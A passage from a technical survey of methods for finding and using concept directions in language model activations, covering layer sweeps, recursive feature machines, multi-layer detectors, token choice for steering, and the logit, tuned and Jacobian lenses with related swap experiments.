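where c(ℓ) is the layer's average output on texts with the concept minus its average output on texts without it. The direction turns whenever c(ℓ) points somewhere new. Suppose the difference for plural nouns is (3, 4) at layer 10, and layers 11 to 20 together add (5, 0). At layer 20 the difference is (8, 4), about 27 degrees away from where it was.

A complex concept may have no direction in the early layers. After the first layer, an activation contains little information beyond the identity of the token and some of its neighbours, so a "sarcasm" direction computed there would mostly pick up words that often occur in sarcastic reviews. In the last layers, the activation has to determine the next token, so a concept that doesn't affect that token may be harder to find.

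### Running a sweep

In a sweep, the researcher computes a direction at each layer from the training texts, measures its accuracy on validation texts, and plots accuracy against depth. This takes little more compute than working at one layer, because a single pass through the model produces the activations at every layer. If the direction is for steering, the researcher also plots how much adding it at each layer changes the output.

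The pushes in the second curve must be comparable across layers. Activations usually get longer with depth, so adding a vector of length 5 might overwhelm an early layer and barely affect a late one. A common fix is to make each push a fixed fraction of the activation's length.

The final accuracy should be measured on a third set of texts, because the best layer's validation accuracy is partly luck. Suppose all 32 layers have a true accuracy of 85% and there are 200 validation texts. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 2.5 points, and if the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 would average about 90%. In practice, classifiers on neighbouring layers misclassify many of the same texts, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

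The accuracy of reading a concept often varies too little between layers to show which layer to use. Sadeghi and Becker tested ten depths in each of three models and found almost constant accuracy from about three eighths of the way up. The layer they had chosen in advance, at 0.44 of the depth, had an average AUROC within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports a similar plateau from layer 13 to layer 23 of a 7-billion-parameter model, so it chose layers by comparing steering results directly, which favoured layer 17 for sentiment and layer 23 for topic. When accuracy is this flat, the average over layers is perhaps more informative than the maximum. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives both for each of its 11 detection tasks.

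The sweep over layers should also cover token positions. In "The dogs by the gate slept", an early layer may encode number only at "dogs", while a later one also encodes it at later tokens. The last token is a natural choice when the concept concerns the whole text, but when it concerns one word, the token that carries the concept is better. Averaging over all tokens avoids choosing a position but dilutes a local concept. For example, if one token in 20 has a reading of 5 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.25. Searching over both layers and positions means comparing more candidates, which makes separate test data even more important.

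### Where reading and steering part ways

Steering works only if later layers respond to the change, and intervening at a later layer leaves fewer of them to do so. At the last layer, adding a vector only shifts the next-token scores by fixed amounts, apart from the effect of the final normalisation.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap between the best layers for reading and for steering emotion in three models that accept text, audio and images. The best layer for reading ranged from 0.29 of the depth to the last layer, depending on the model, while the best layer for steering stayed between 0.48 and 0.74. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers, reading peaked at the last one. Adding a "joy" direction there raised the probability that a separate classifier assigned to joy by only 0.02, the same as a random direction. Adding joy directions at four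 middle layers raised it by 0.55, and the paper bases its claim of a 26-fold gap on this difference.

That figure overstates the effect of depth because it compares four pushes with one. A single push at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, but with only 30 prompts the confidence interval just included zero. The reading peak also comes from probes trained on audio or images and tested on text, and an ordinary text probe might well peak elsewhere. Still, a researcher who followed the reading curve would have chosen the last layer, which was clearly a poor place to steer.

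The best layers for reading and steering sometimes coincide. *Steering Without Breaking* compares two diffusion language models with the same architecture but different training objectives. Diffusion models produce text by repeatedly refining all of it instead of writing from left to right. In one model, reading accuracy peaked at layer 8, but layers 5–7 steered best, moving the output by 74 percentage points between the two extremes. In the other, layers 8–10 were best for both reading and steering, and moved the output by 91 points, compared with 39 for layers 5–7. The paper attributes the difference to the training objective, but two models are limited evidence.

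The effect of steering at one layer can also fade in later layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a happiness direction at a single layer where probes worked well raised the happiness reading there, but the effect vanished within a few layers and the model's behaviour did not change. The paper suggests that the later layers corrected the change. Steering over a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output. The vectors were probe weights, which often steer worse than differences in means, so the effect of a better direction might have lasted longer.

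### Recursive feature machines

One can use all the layers instead of choosing one. Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin did this for both reading and steering in a 2025 preprint, and published a much-expanded study in *Science* in February 2026. They computed the direction at each layer with a recursive feature machine (RFM), which Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Belkin and a colleague had introduced in *Science* in 2024. An RFM is an algorithm that learns a nonlinear predictor of the concept and extracts the directions the predictor is most sensitive to.

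The first step is kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new activation from its closeness to the training activations h₁, …, hₙ:

f(h) = α₁K(h, h₁) + α₂K(h, h₂) + … + αₙK(h, hₙ).

The kernel K measures closeness. In a follow-up study, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, give it as

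K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L).

The matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance, and L sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. M starts as the identity matrix, so the distance is initially the ordinary Euclidean distance, and two activations a distance L apart have a closeness of 0.37. The weights can be computed directly as α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is now the table of closeness values between all pairs of training activations, y is the list of labels, and λ limits overfitting.

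The second step is to compute the gradient gᵢ of f at each training activation. This vector shows how fast the prediction changes as each entry changes. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is the matrix

G = (g₁g₁ᵀ + g₂g₂ᵀ + … + gₙgₙᵀ) / n.

For two gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1), G has 9 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the cross terms cancel. The prediction is much more sensitive to the first entry than to the second.

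The algorithm then replaces M with G and returns to the first step. In the example, a difference of 1 in the first entry now adds three times as much distance as the same difference in the second, so the new predictor depends mostly on the first entry. The early preprint used eight rounds at each layer.

The concept direction is the top eigenvector of the final matrix, which is the unit vector v that maximises the average of (v·gᵢ)². This has the same form as the first principal component of paired differences, with gradients in place of differences. Using gradients removes one of that method's weaknesses. If text length varies greatly and doesn't predict the label, it dominates the differences but should have little effect on the gradients. A confound that does predict the label is still a problem. The labels determine the sign, as they do for principal components.

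If f were linear, every gradient would be the same vector w, and the top eigenvector would be w too. The method can differ from linear regression only where f is nonlinear. For "expresses a strong opinion", the prediction rises towards both very positive and very negative reviews, so the gradients point in opposite directions along the sentiment axis. Squaring removes the sign, so an RFM would find that axis even though the difference in means is close to zero. A threshold on the projection still wouldn't separate strong opinions from lukewarm ones, but a nonlinear rule applied to the projection could.

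RFMs also accept graded labels. In the preprint, the researchers used activations on Amazon appliance reviews to predict the reviews' one-to-five-star ratings. They then added the resulting directions while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B reviewed 100 "average" items. Changing the strength of the added directions produced moderate average ratings as well as extreme ones.

### Joining the layers into one detector

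To read a concept from all layers at once, Beaglehole and colleagues trained a second predictor on the readings of the first ones:

1. On the training texts, compute one or a few directions at every layer.
2. Run a separate set of validation texts through the model and project the activation at each layer onto that layer's directions. With 32 layers and two directions each, every text yields 64 numbers.
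3. Train a second predictor, such as linear regression or another RFM, to predict the label from those numbers.
4. Measure its accuracy on a third set.

The second predictor needs fresh texts because a badly overfitted layer would look perfect on its own training examples and receive too much weight.

Combining layers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each of n readings has a random error with variance 1, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of the readings has variance

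ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

With 32 layers, the standard deviation of the error falls from 1 to 0.72 if ρ = 0.5, but only to 0.95 if ρ = 0.9. The residual stream carries most of its contents from one layer to the next, so the correlations are likely to be high and the gains modest.

An early version of the preprint supports this for Llama-3.1-8B. On HaluEval, a set of correct and made-up answers, the combined layers scored about 93.8% and the best single layer 92.8%. On HaluEval-Wild, a set of questions from real users, a single layer scored higher than the combined layers, possibly because there was too little data. The researchers had only 250 validation texts per split for this dataset, and for the six-class version of the task they kept six directions per layer, which would give the second predictor 192 numbers for each text.

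The same version compares F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on three other datasets and three models. Combining the RFM readings across layers with linear regression gave a higher F1 than the best single RFM layer in seven of the nine cases. The gains were large for toxic chat messages, where F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.65 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.63 to 0.71 in Gemma-2-9B. For truthful and dishonest answers, no model's F1 changed by more than 0.01.

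The second predictor should be chosen as carefully as the first. For toxic messages in Llama-3.1-8B, an RFM as the second predictor did better than linear regression (0.72 against 0.65). On a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, it did much worse (0.69 against 0.82, with 0.81 for the best single layer). For that dataset, the researchers had to train and validate on the same small set, and the RFM, being flexible, probably overfitted it.

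### Steering every layer, and the 512 concepts

To steer the model, the preprint's method adds εvₗ to the activation h at each layer ℓ, where vₗ is the direction computed at that layer and ε is the same for all layers. The stream carries each addition forward, so a small ε can have a large effect. Over 31 layers, the additions would total 31ε if the directions were all the same, and √31·ε, or about 5.6ε, if they were all perpendicular. The actual total also depends on how the layers respond to earlier additions, so researchers find a workable ε by trial.

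The choice of rule mattered for some tasks but not others. When the researchers steered models from Python to JavaScript, RFM directions worked best and principal components never produced a valid translation. For translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well. The researchers were puzzled that any of them worked. Telling English from Chinese is trivial, and there is no obvious reason why a vector that distinguishes them should also make a model translate.

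The published study tested many more concepts, 512 in all, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. They fell into five classes: fears (of marriage, insects or buttons), experts (such as a medievalist), moods (boastful, detachedly amused), fondness for a place (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace). UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples. The method also worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi, and directions transferred well between human languages, which suggests that they represent more than English vocabulary. The researchers could not test closed models such as Claude because the method requires access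 to the activations.

The study also concluded that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". That finding looks less certain after Davarmanesh and colleagues reran the 512 concepts with different choices of token and label.

### How much the token matters

Each example in this benchmark pairs a general statement, such as "Life is what you make of it", with a request for the model's thoughts. Half begin with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage." In Llama-3.1-8B, every prompt ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the header of the assistant's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The original study always took its activations from the closing marker.

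Davarmanesh and colleagues tried all four. They also tried separately choosing, at each layer, the token that attended most to the added instruction. GPT-4o then judged the steered model's answers to five questions per concept. The table gives the share of successful answers. This measure is generous because each question counted as a success if any of several steering strengths worked.

| Source of the activation | Fears (RFM) | Moods (RFM) | All classes (RFM) | All classes (difference in means) |
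|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 72.5% | 61.3% | 49.4% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 78.8% | 26.6% | 24.3% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 99.0% | 49.3% | 42.1% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 96.9% | 39.9% | 40.0% |
| Chosen at each layer | 72.7% | 99.0% | 78.2% | 74.4% |

Most of the fears are steerable with directions taken two tokens before the closing marker, but hardly any are with directions taken at the marker itself. Testing only the marker would therefore wrongly suggest that this model has directions for moods but few for fears. The choice of token also matters far more than the method for computing the direction. Switching from an RFM to the difference in means loses 4 points when the token varies by layer, while the fixed tokens differ by up to 35 points.

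Davarmanesh and colleagues also changed the labels. An instruction to fear snakes should affect "What is your greatest fear?" more than "What color is the sky?", yet both prompts normally get the label 1. They replaced the 1 with the chosen token's attention to the instruction. Success rose from 78.2% to 94.8% with RFMs and from 50.8% to 83.5% with linear regression. They had tried more steering strengths with the graded labels than with the binary ones, but trying the same range with the binary labels barely helped.

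The apparent advantage of larger models may partly reflect how well one experimental setup happened to suit them. With binary labels, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.0% and the newer Llama-3.3-70B scored 74.7%, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 78.2%. With graded labels, the two large models scored 72.5% and 83.0%, respectively, and the small model beat both. Tripling the number of examples brought the large models to about 85%.

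Attention also offers a guide to which layers to steer. For each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues counted how often the chosen token paid significantly more attention to the instruction than chance would predict. Steering the layers with the highest counts worked much better than steering those with the lowest. In the 8-billion-parameter model the counts were highest in layers 5–20, but steering all the layers still gave the best results. In Llama-3.3-70B about 70 of the 80 layers were best, and half of them did nearly as well. For personas and places, that model had two separate bands, at layers 10–40 and 65–75, which a search for a single best layer would miss. (The J-lens, a way to derive directions from a model's vocabulary, also gives sensible readings only over part of the depth.)

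### Comparing directions between layers

A sweep produces one direction per layer. Comparing these directions by cosine similarity makes sense because all the layers share one residual stream, and neurons seem to write to it in a nearly fixed basis.

A high similarity shows that one direction would work at both layers, at least approximately, but not that the layers in between did anything with the concept. If they added nothing related to it, c(ℓ) would be zero at each of them, and the vector would pass through unchanged, giving a similarity of exactly 1.

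To find where a model writes a concept, Su and colleagues compared the concept's direction with the output of each attention head instead of with the whole residual stream. For "French" in Gemma-2-2B, the five most similar heads were all in layer 16 or above, out of 26 layers. Reversing the outputs of those five heads cut the share of French questions answered in French from 85% to under 2%, so the comparison had found heads that the model relies on to answer in French.

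A low similarity is harder to interpret. The later layers may have added a new vector for the concept or erased the old one. The examples may contain a confound that only one of the layers represents. The difference may also not matter. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for reading and steering the same concept differed within a single layer in 59 of 60 combinations of depth, model and concept. A comparison across layers should therefore at least use directions found by the same rule.

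Noise also lowers the similarity between directions from different layers. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, a direction from 50 examples per class had a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the true one. Two such directions from separate examples would have a similarity of about 0.38 (0.62²), even if the true direction were identical at both layers. The blogger bamdad, in *Same recipe, different curves*, checked for this by recomputing directions at the same layer from random 70% subsets of the data. In a Mistral model, the similarity between runs was 0.95 for sentiment and 0.93 for verbosity. For formality, three comparisons gave −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69, so a low similarity between two layers would not have shown that the direction differed between them. Subsets of this size share most of their examples, which raises the similarities somewhat.

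If s₁ and s₂ are the similarities between directions from two separate halves of the data at each of two layers, and s is the similarity between the layers, then the similarity without noise is roughly

s / √(s₁s₂).

With s₁ = s₂ = 0.64 and s = 0.48, the corrected value is 0.75. The two directions compared to get s should also come from different halves of the data. The residual stream carries each text's peculiarities into later layers, so directions computed from the same texts share some noise and look more alike than they should.

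Testing a direction at another layer is often more useful than measuring its angle to that layer's own direction. A researcher can use the direction from layer 10 to read and steer at layer 20, then compare the results with those of layer 20's own direction. Two directions 40 degrees apart may classify held-out texts equally well, in which case the angle hardly matters for reading. If the layer 10 direction reads well at layer 20 but no longer steers, it probably lacks something that later layers respond to.

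## Deriving directions from the model's vocabulary

Because a language model converts its activations into scores for tokens, researchers can use its vocabulary to derive tens of thousands of directions at once without labelled examples. If a direction at some layer reliably raises the score of "red", it is a reasonable candidate for the concept of red.

### The logit lens

At its last step, a model rescales the final activation (normalisation) and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row, u, with the rescaled activation. So at the last layer, u is already a direction for its token.

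The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this output step to the activation at a middle layer. It ranks tokens as the model would if the remaining layers did nothing, and it needs no training. This is a decent approximation late in a model, where only a few layers can still add to the residual stream. In early layers, it relies on a concept having the same direction there as in the last layer, which is often false. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried it on a question that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could answer with "red" only by first working out that the question was about Mars. In the upper layers the logit lens gave "Mars" and then "red", but below 58% of the depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026)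 cites earlier findings that the method is biased towards certain tokens whatever the input and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

### The tuned lens

One remedy is to learn a translation from each layer to the last. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues trained a matrix and an offset for each layer so that applying them before the output step gave probabilities close to the model's final ones. This tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens did on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

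The tuned lens predicts the output well, which is a drawback if the aim is to find out what an activation contains partway through the model. On the Mars question, it ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth onwards and "Mars" lower. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens's trained matrix did almost nothing in the first third of the model. The lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from the offset, which is the same for every input.

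Neel Nanda explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that training a regression to predict final activations from middle ones goes wrong because the regression learns whatever tends to follow when a concept is present, including what later layers usually compute from it. A derivative avoids this because it measures the effect of an increase in the concept that is too small to set off that further computation.

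### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses such a derivative. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues computed the matrix

J = average of ∂z(t′) / ∂h(t),

where h(t) is the activation at that layer and token position t, and z(t′) is the final-layer activation at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. Each derivative is a Jacobian, a table of d × d numbers. The number in row i and column j is how much entry i of z(t′) changes per unit of change in entry j of h(t), for very small changes. The average covers the pairs of positions in a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text resembling the model's training data.

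Multiplying by the output matrix converts changes in the final activation into changes in token scores. The product W_U J has one row for each token, which in column form is

v = Jᵀu,

and this J-lens vector is the token's direction at that layer. To read an activation h, one computes Jh and applies the usual normalisation and output matrix, which amounts to ranking the tokens by v·h. (The final normalisation also multiplies each entry by a fixed learned number, which has to go into u first.)

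Suppose activations have two entries. Raising the first entry of h by a small amount ε changes the final activation by (0.2ε, 0.3ε), and raising the second changes it by (1.5ε, 0.1ε). If the output row for "red" is (1, 0), the score for "red" depends only on the first entry of the final activation, so the direction for "red" at this layer is (0.2, 1.5). The J-lens gives the activation (0, 2) a score of 3 for "red", but the logit lens gives it 0 because it still uses (1, 0).

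Averaging over prompts makes v a direction for a concept in general. In a question about legs, a push towards "spider" might raise the score of "8", and in a story about an attic it might raise "web". Those effects depend on the context and mostly average out over many texts, while the effect on the word "spider" itself should remain. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that v is also the steepest steering direction to first order, meaning that among all tiny pushes of the same length, the one along v raises the token's average score the most.

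Including later positions matters too. In Nanda's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model already retrieves basketball at "Jordan", but "basketball" is an unlikely next word there. It becomes likely three or four words later, and a derivative that includes later positions can capture this. According to Nanda, versions of the J-lens that consider only the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests.

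The calculation needs no labels, but for each prompt it takes one backward pass through the network per entry of the final activation. With 4,096 entries, a thousand prompts would need about 4 million passes, and 25 prompts would need about 100,000. Small samples work nearly as well. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens beat the other two lenses with as few as 10 prompts, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses for open models, uses 25. Nanda's group fitted one to a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour, using four prompts and eight GPUs. A lens is specific to one version of a model's weights, as *U-Space* (2026) notes, so a model may need a new lens after further training.

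### Finding words the model does not write

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The word might be the planet in a two-step question, the rhyme planned for the end of a line, or the correct spelling of a mistyped word. In all six sets, the J-lens ranked these words higher than the other lenses did. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and for passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and substantial for the other four sets. The tuned lens came last.

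In one arithmetic example, the larger model Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The J-lens ranked 21 first at about 71% of the depth, 42 roughly eight percentage points deeper, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's actual next token through most of the network. One would expect this if it shows intermediate results, but it also means that next-token accuracy is a poor test of the J-lens.

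### The J-space

There are far more tokens than entries in an activation, so a weighted sum of J-lens vectors can equal any activation if it can include any number of them, with positive or negative weights. The J-space is much smaller because it contains only sums of at most k J-lens vectors with positive weights. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k to 25 or less. If activations had two entries, the vocabulary had five tokens and k were 1, the J-space would be five rays from the origin, and nearly every activation would lie outside it. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, which they approximated with the gradient pursuit algorithm.

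To estimate how many vectors are in use at once, the researchers kept adding J-lens vectors until another one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. The median number of vectors was near zero in the first third of the model and about 25 in the middle layers. Those vectors never explained more than 10% of the activations' variance beyond what random directions explained. A list of tokens is therefore a very incomplete description of what an activation contains.

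### Swapping one concept for another

The main test of whether the model uses these directions is a swap in lens coordinates. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of the source and target tokens, and let c be the amounts of the two vectors that best fit the activation h. Exchanging the two amounts gives c′, and the new activation is

h′ = h + V(c′ − c).

Suppose the vector for "France" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "China" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and h is (3, 0, 5). The amounts are 3 of France and 0 of China, and after the swap h′ is (1.8, 2.4, 5). The third entry stays the same because both vectors are 0 there. The method fits both amounts together because, as with "cat" and "happy", a plain projection would include some of France in the amount of China.

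In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the middle layers changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appears in the prompt. Across 50 similar two-step questions, the intended answer ranked first after such swaps in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

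Swapping the "spider" vector could change the answer directly if that vector contains a bit of "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the vectors of the answers themselves. In successful trials, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the two swaps work differently.

They then tested whether one swap works for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to China's. Across 16 question templates about countries, months, animals and number words, the intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was applied at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept's vector was only weakly present, especially for number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space,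 or it may represent them there in directions that don't match the tokens.

Swapping a concept's J-lens vector for another does not affect every use of the concept. In a test on eight passages in various languages, swapping the vector for the language's name changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or an author who wrote in it. When the model had to continue a Spanish passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-lens vector for "Spanish" therefore captures the concept in a form that the model can name and reason with, and some other representation must control which language the model writes.

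### The part of a concept inside the J-space

These directions are very different from ones computed from examples for the same concept. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split each resulting concept vector into a J-space component, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component held a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees between the two.

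The researchers then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They replaced the item it had chosen with one that was not among its ten most likely answers. Swapping along pure J-lens vectors brought the new item into the top five outputs in 88% of trials, compared with 59% for the J-space components and 5% for the remainders. When they held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, the effect of the remainders fell to zero.

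Two features of the design make the gap look larger than it might otherwise be. First, the researchers rescaled every push to the same size. The J-space component accounts for only 6–7% of the variance, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and rescaling amplified it much more than the remainder. Second, a J-lens vector is by definition a direction that raises the score of its word, so its success is not very surprising when the test is whether the model says that word.

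A second version of the experiment avoids the latter problem by using two-step questions, where the output is not the swapped word. The J-space components, which here held 10–15% of the variance, changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 trials, compared with 60% for pure J-lens vectors and 28% for the remainders. The rate for the remainders fell to 6% when the J-lens coordinates were held fixed. This version gives the stronger evidence that such reasoning depends mostly on the small part inside the J-space.

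To remove the J-space, the researchers deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at every position over a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. In the widest band tested, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were almost unaffected.

### Steering vectors made from tokens

Researchers can steer a model with a token's J-lens vectors, without any examples. They take the token's vector at each of several layers, rescale it, and add it to the activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as an advantage over the logit and tuned lenses, which researchers have mostly used to read activations.

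An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that such a vector does more than make the model immediately write the word. They told Sonnet 4.5 that a thought might have been planted in its activations and asked what it detected, while adding the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model named lightning where it had to report the thought, but did not write the word earlier in its reply. It reported the added concept in most trials with such vectors.

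Nanda expects errors in J-lens vectors to matter more for steering than for reading. Deleting a slightly wrong vector removes only part of the concept, and subtracting more of it to compensate also adds more of the error. Nanda's group ran into this problem in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose vocabulary has many Chinese tokens. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" ranked highly on ambiguous sentences. When the group subtracted these tokens' vectors, the model was less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model praised the egg's nutritional value instead of explaining the joke. The result is only suggestive, because deleting the vectors had little effect and the group had chosen the prompts because these tokens ranked highly on them.

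Token vectors can also help interpret a direction found by another method. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) ranks tokens by the dot product of their J-lens vectors with the direction, and also looks for a few J-lens vectors whose sum approximates it. If the top tokens for a "politeness" direction were all names of dishes, the examples used to find it would probably have a confound. But most of a typical concept vector lies outside the J-space, so a sensible list of tokens does not show that the rest of the direction is free of confounds.

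### Early and late layers

In the Claude models, J-lens readings are interpretable between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and those in the last few layers reflect the model's prediction of the next token. In the middle band, the same token often stays at the top of the ranking across several neighbouring positions, as one would expect if it represented a topic or an intermediate result.

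The noise in early layers could mean that they contain nothing for the lens to read, or that the lens reads them badly. To look for a change without relying on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation lay between those for the two pure inputs, roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the depth, it jumped close to one or the other, which suggests that something in the model changes at that point.

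The lens also causes part of the problem. *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) modifies the method by treating certain nonlinear factors, such as the denominator in each normalisation, as constants when computing derivatives. This is meant to stop errors from building up over many layers. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't find it until layer 14. On average, the R-lens did better in every model except the smallest of each of the two architectures tested, and its lead grew with model size. Deleting R-lens directions also generally reduced accuracy on two-step questions more than deleting J-lens directions did. So if the J-lens doesn't find a concept in an early layer, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

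### Results on open models

Anthropic invited Nanda to review the work and shared a draft in advance, so Nanda's group could repeat parts of it on Qwen 3.6 27B. In the review, Nanda accepts the central claim that models keep intermediate results in a shared set of directions that the J-lens partly captures. In the replication, tests with foreign-language prompts and misspelled words worked, and swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of setup mistakes or because the model was less capable. For two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked at least as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so this test could not rule out the simpler explanation that the timing results had ruled out in Claude. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be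 closely related.

The J-lens finds less in smaller models. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial that tests a model with 0.8 billion parameters, reports that the J-lens does better than the logit lens in a middle band of layers. However, its scores were low on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.039 on the rhyme test, compared with 0.031 for the logit lens, and 0.053 on the association test, compared with 0.003.

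*J-Lens*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, reports that the J-lens failed on GPT-2. The logit lens was better at recovering the next token at all 11 layers tested in the small version and 22 of 23 in the medium one. It was also better at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which counts more against the J-lens because that method averages over later positions. But neither test measures whether a lens can find a concept that the model computes without writing it, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The post is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens improves on the logit lens in every model, but it is weak evidence about whether the J-lens finds intermediate concepts in large ones.

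### What the approximation leaves out

A single matrix per layer approximates everything the later layers do, in every context. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse this matrix as the best linear approximation near a given activation, which becomes biased when applied globally. They also argue that the average over future outputs mostly reflects a few concepts over a short stretch of upcoming text. Using several matrices per layer might improve the approximation. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the eight with learned weights.

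Even a perfect list of tokens leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about spiders' legs or from a story about eight people running from a spider. Gurnee and colleagues also could not interpret the top tokens at some positions in the middle layers.

The method's novelty is also disputed. *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, a newsletter article, relays an objection by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who quotes the paper's statement that the logit lens captures "much of the workspace-like structure". That is true, and averaging Jacobians also has a precedent in earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues on relations between facts. But in all three Claude models, swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens vectors.

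Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes the term "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness, but acknowledges that its results don't establish whether Claude is conscious. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close parallels between the J-space and the brain's workspace, along with limits to the comparison. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, Hoel objects that Anthropic's paper keeps little of the theory beyond what naturally goes with being able to report a concept, so most of its results have a more mundane explanation. This debate matters little for finding concept directions, because whether the France–China swap works doesn't depend on what the space is called.

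### Concepts longer than one token

The biggest practical limit is that J-lens vectors exist only for single tokens. "Photosynthesis" may appear only as "phot", and "black hole" only as "black", which could also be the start of "black coffee". Averaging the tokens' vectors doesn't solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a template lens for longer words. Claude wrote short passages for each of about 12,700 common words, each ending just before the word would naturally appear. For each word, the researchers averaged the activations at the ends of its passages, subtracted the overall average, and put the difference into the formula that Sadeghi and Becker used to convert between the difference in means and a linear discriminant. The template lens therefore uses labelled examples again, now written by a language model. If activations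 were normally distributed, it would also approximate the average derivative that the J-lens computes. Swapping the vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which the J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" could not do. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes gives the final answer too early. It also needs a few hundred passages per word and a word list chosen in advance.

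The oracle lens uses one model trained to propose phrases for an activation, without a fixed list to choose from, and another trained to turn phrases into vectors. At a line of faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which is far more informative than any single token. But Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, estimate that preparing the lens for one layer takes 2,000–4,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

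The paper's own method, Concept Lens, needs much less preparation. It treats high-ranking J-lens tokens as possible first tokens of a concept's name and has the model complete them given the original prompt, so "black" can become "black hole". It then inserts each candidate into a fixed text that says to remember the concept and continues with "The capital of France is Paris." To get a vector for the candidate, it subtracts the usual activation at each position in that last sentence and averages the results. Finally, it uses the Jacobian to compare this vector with the activation being read.

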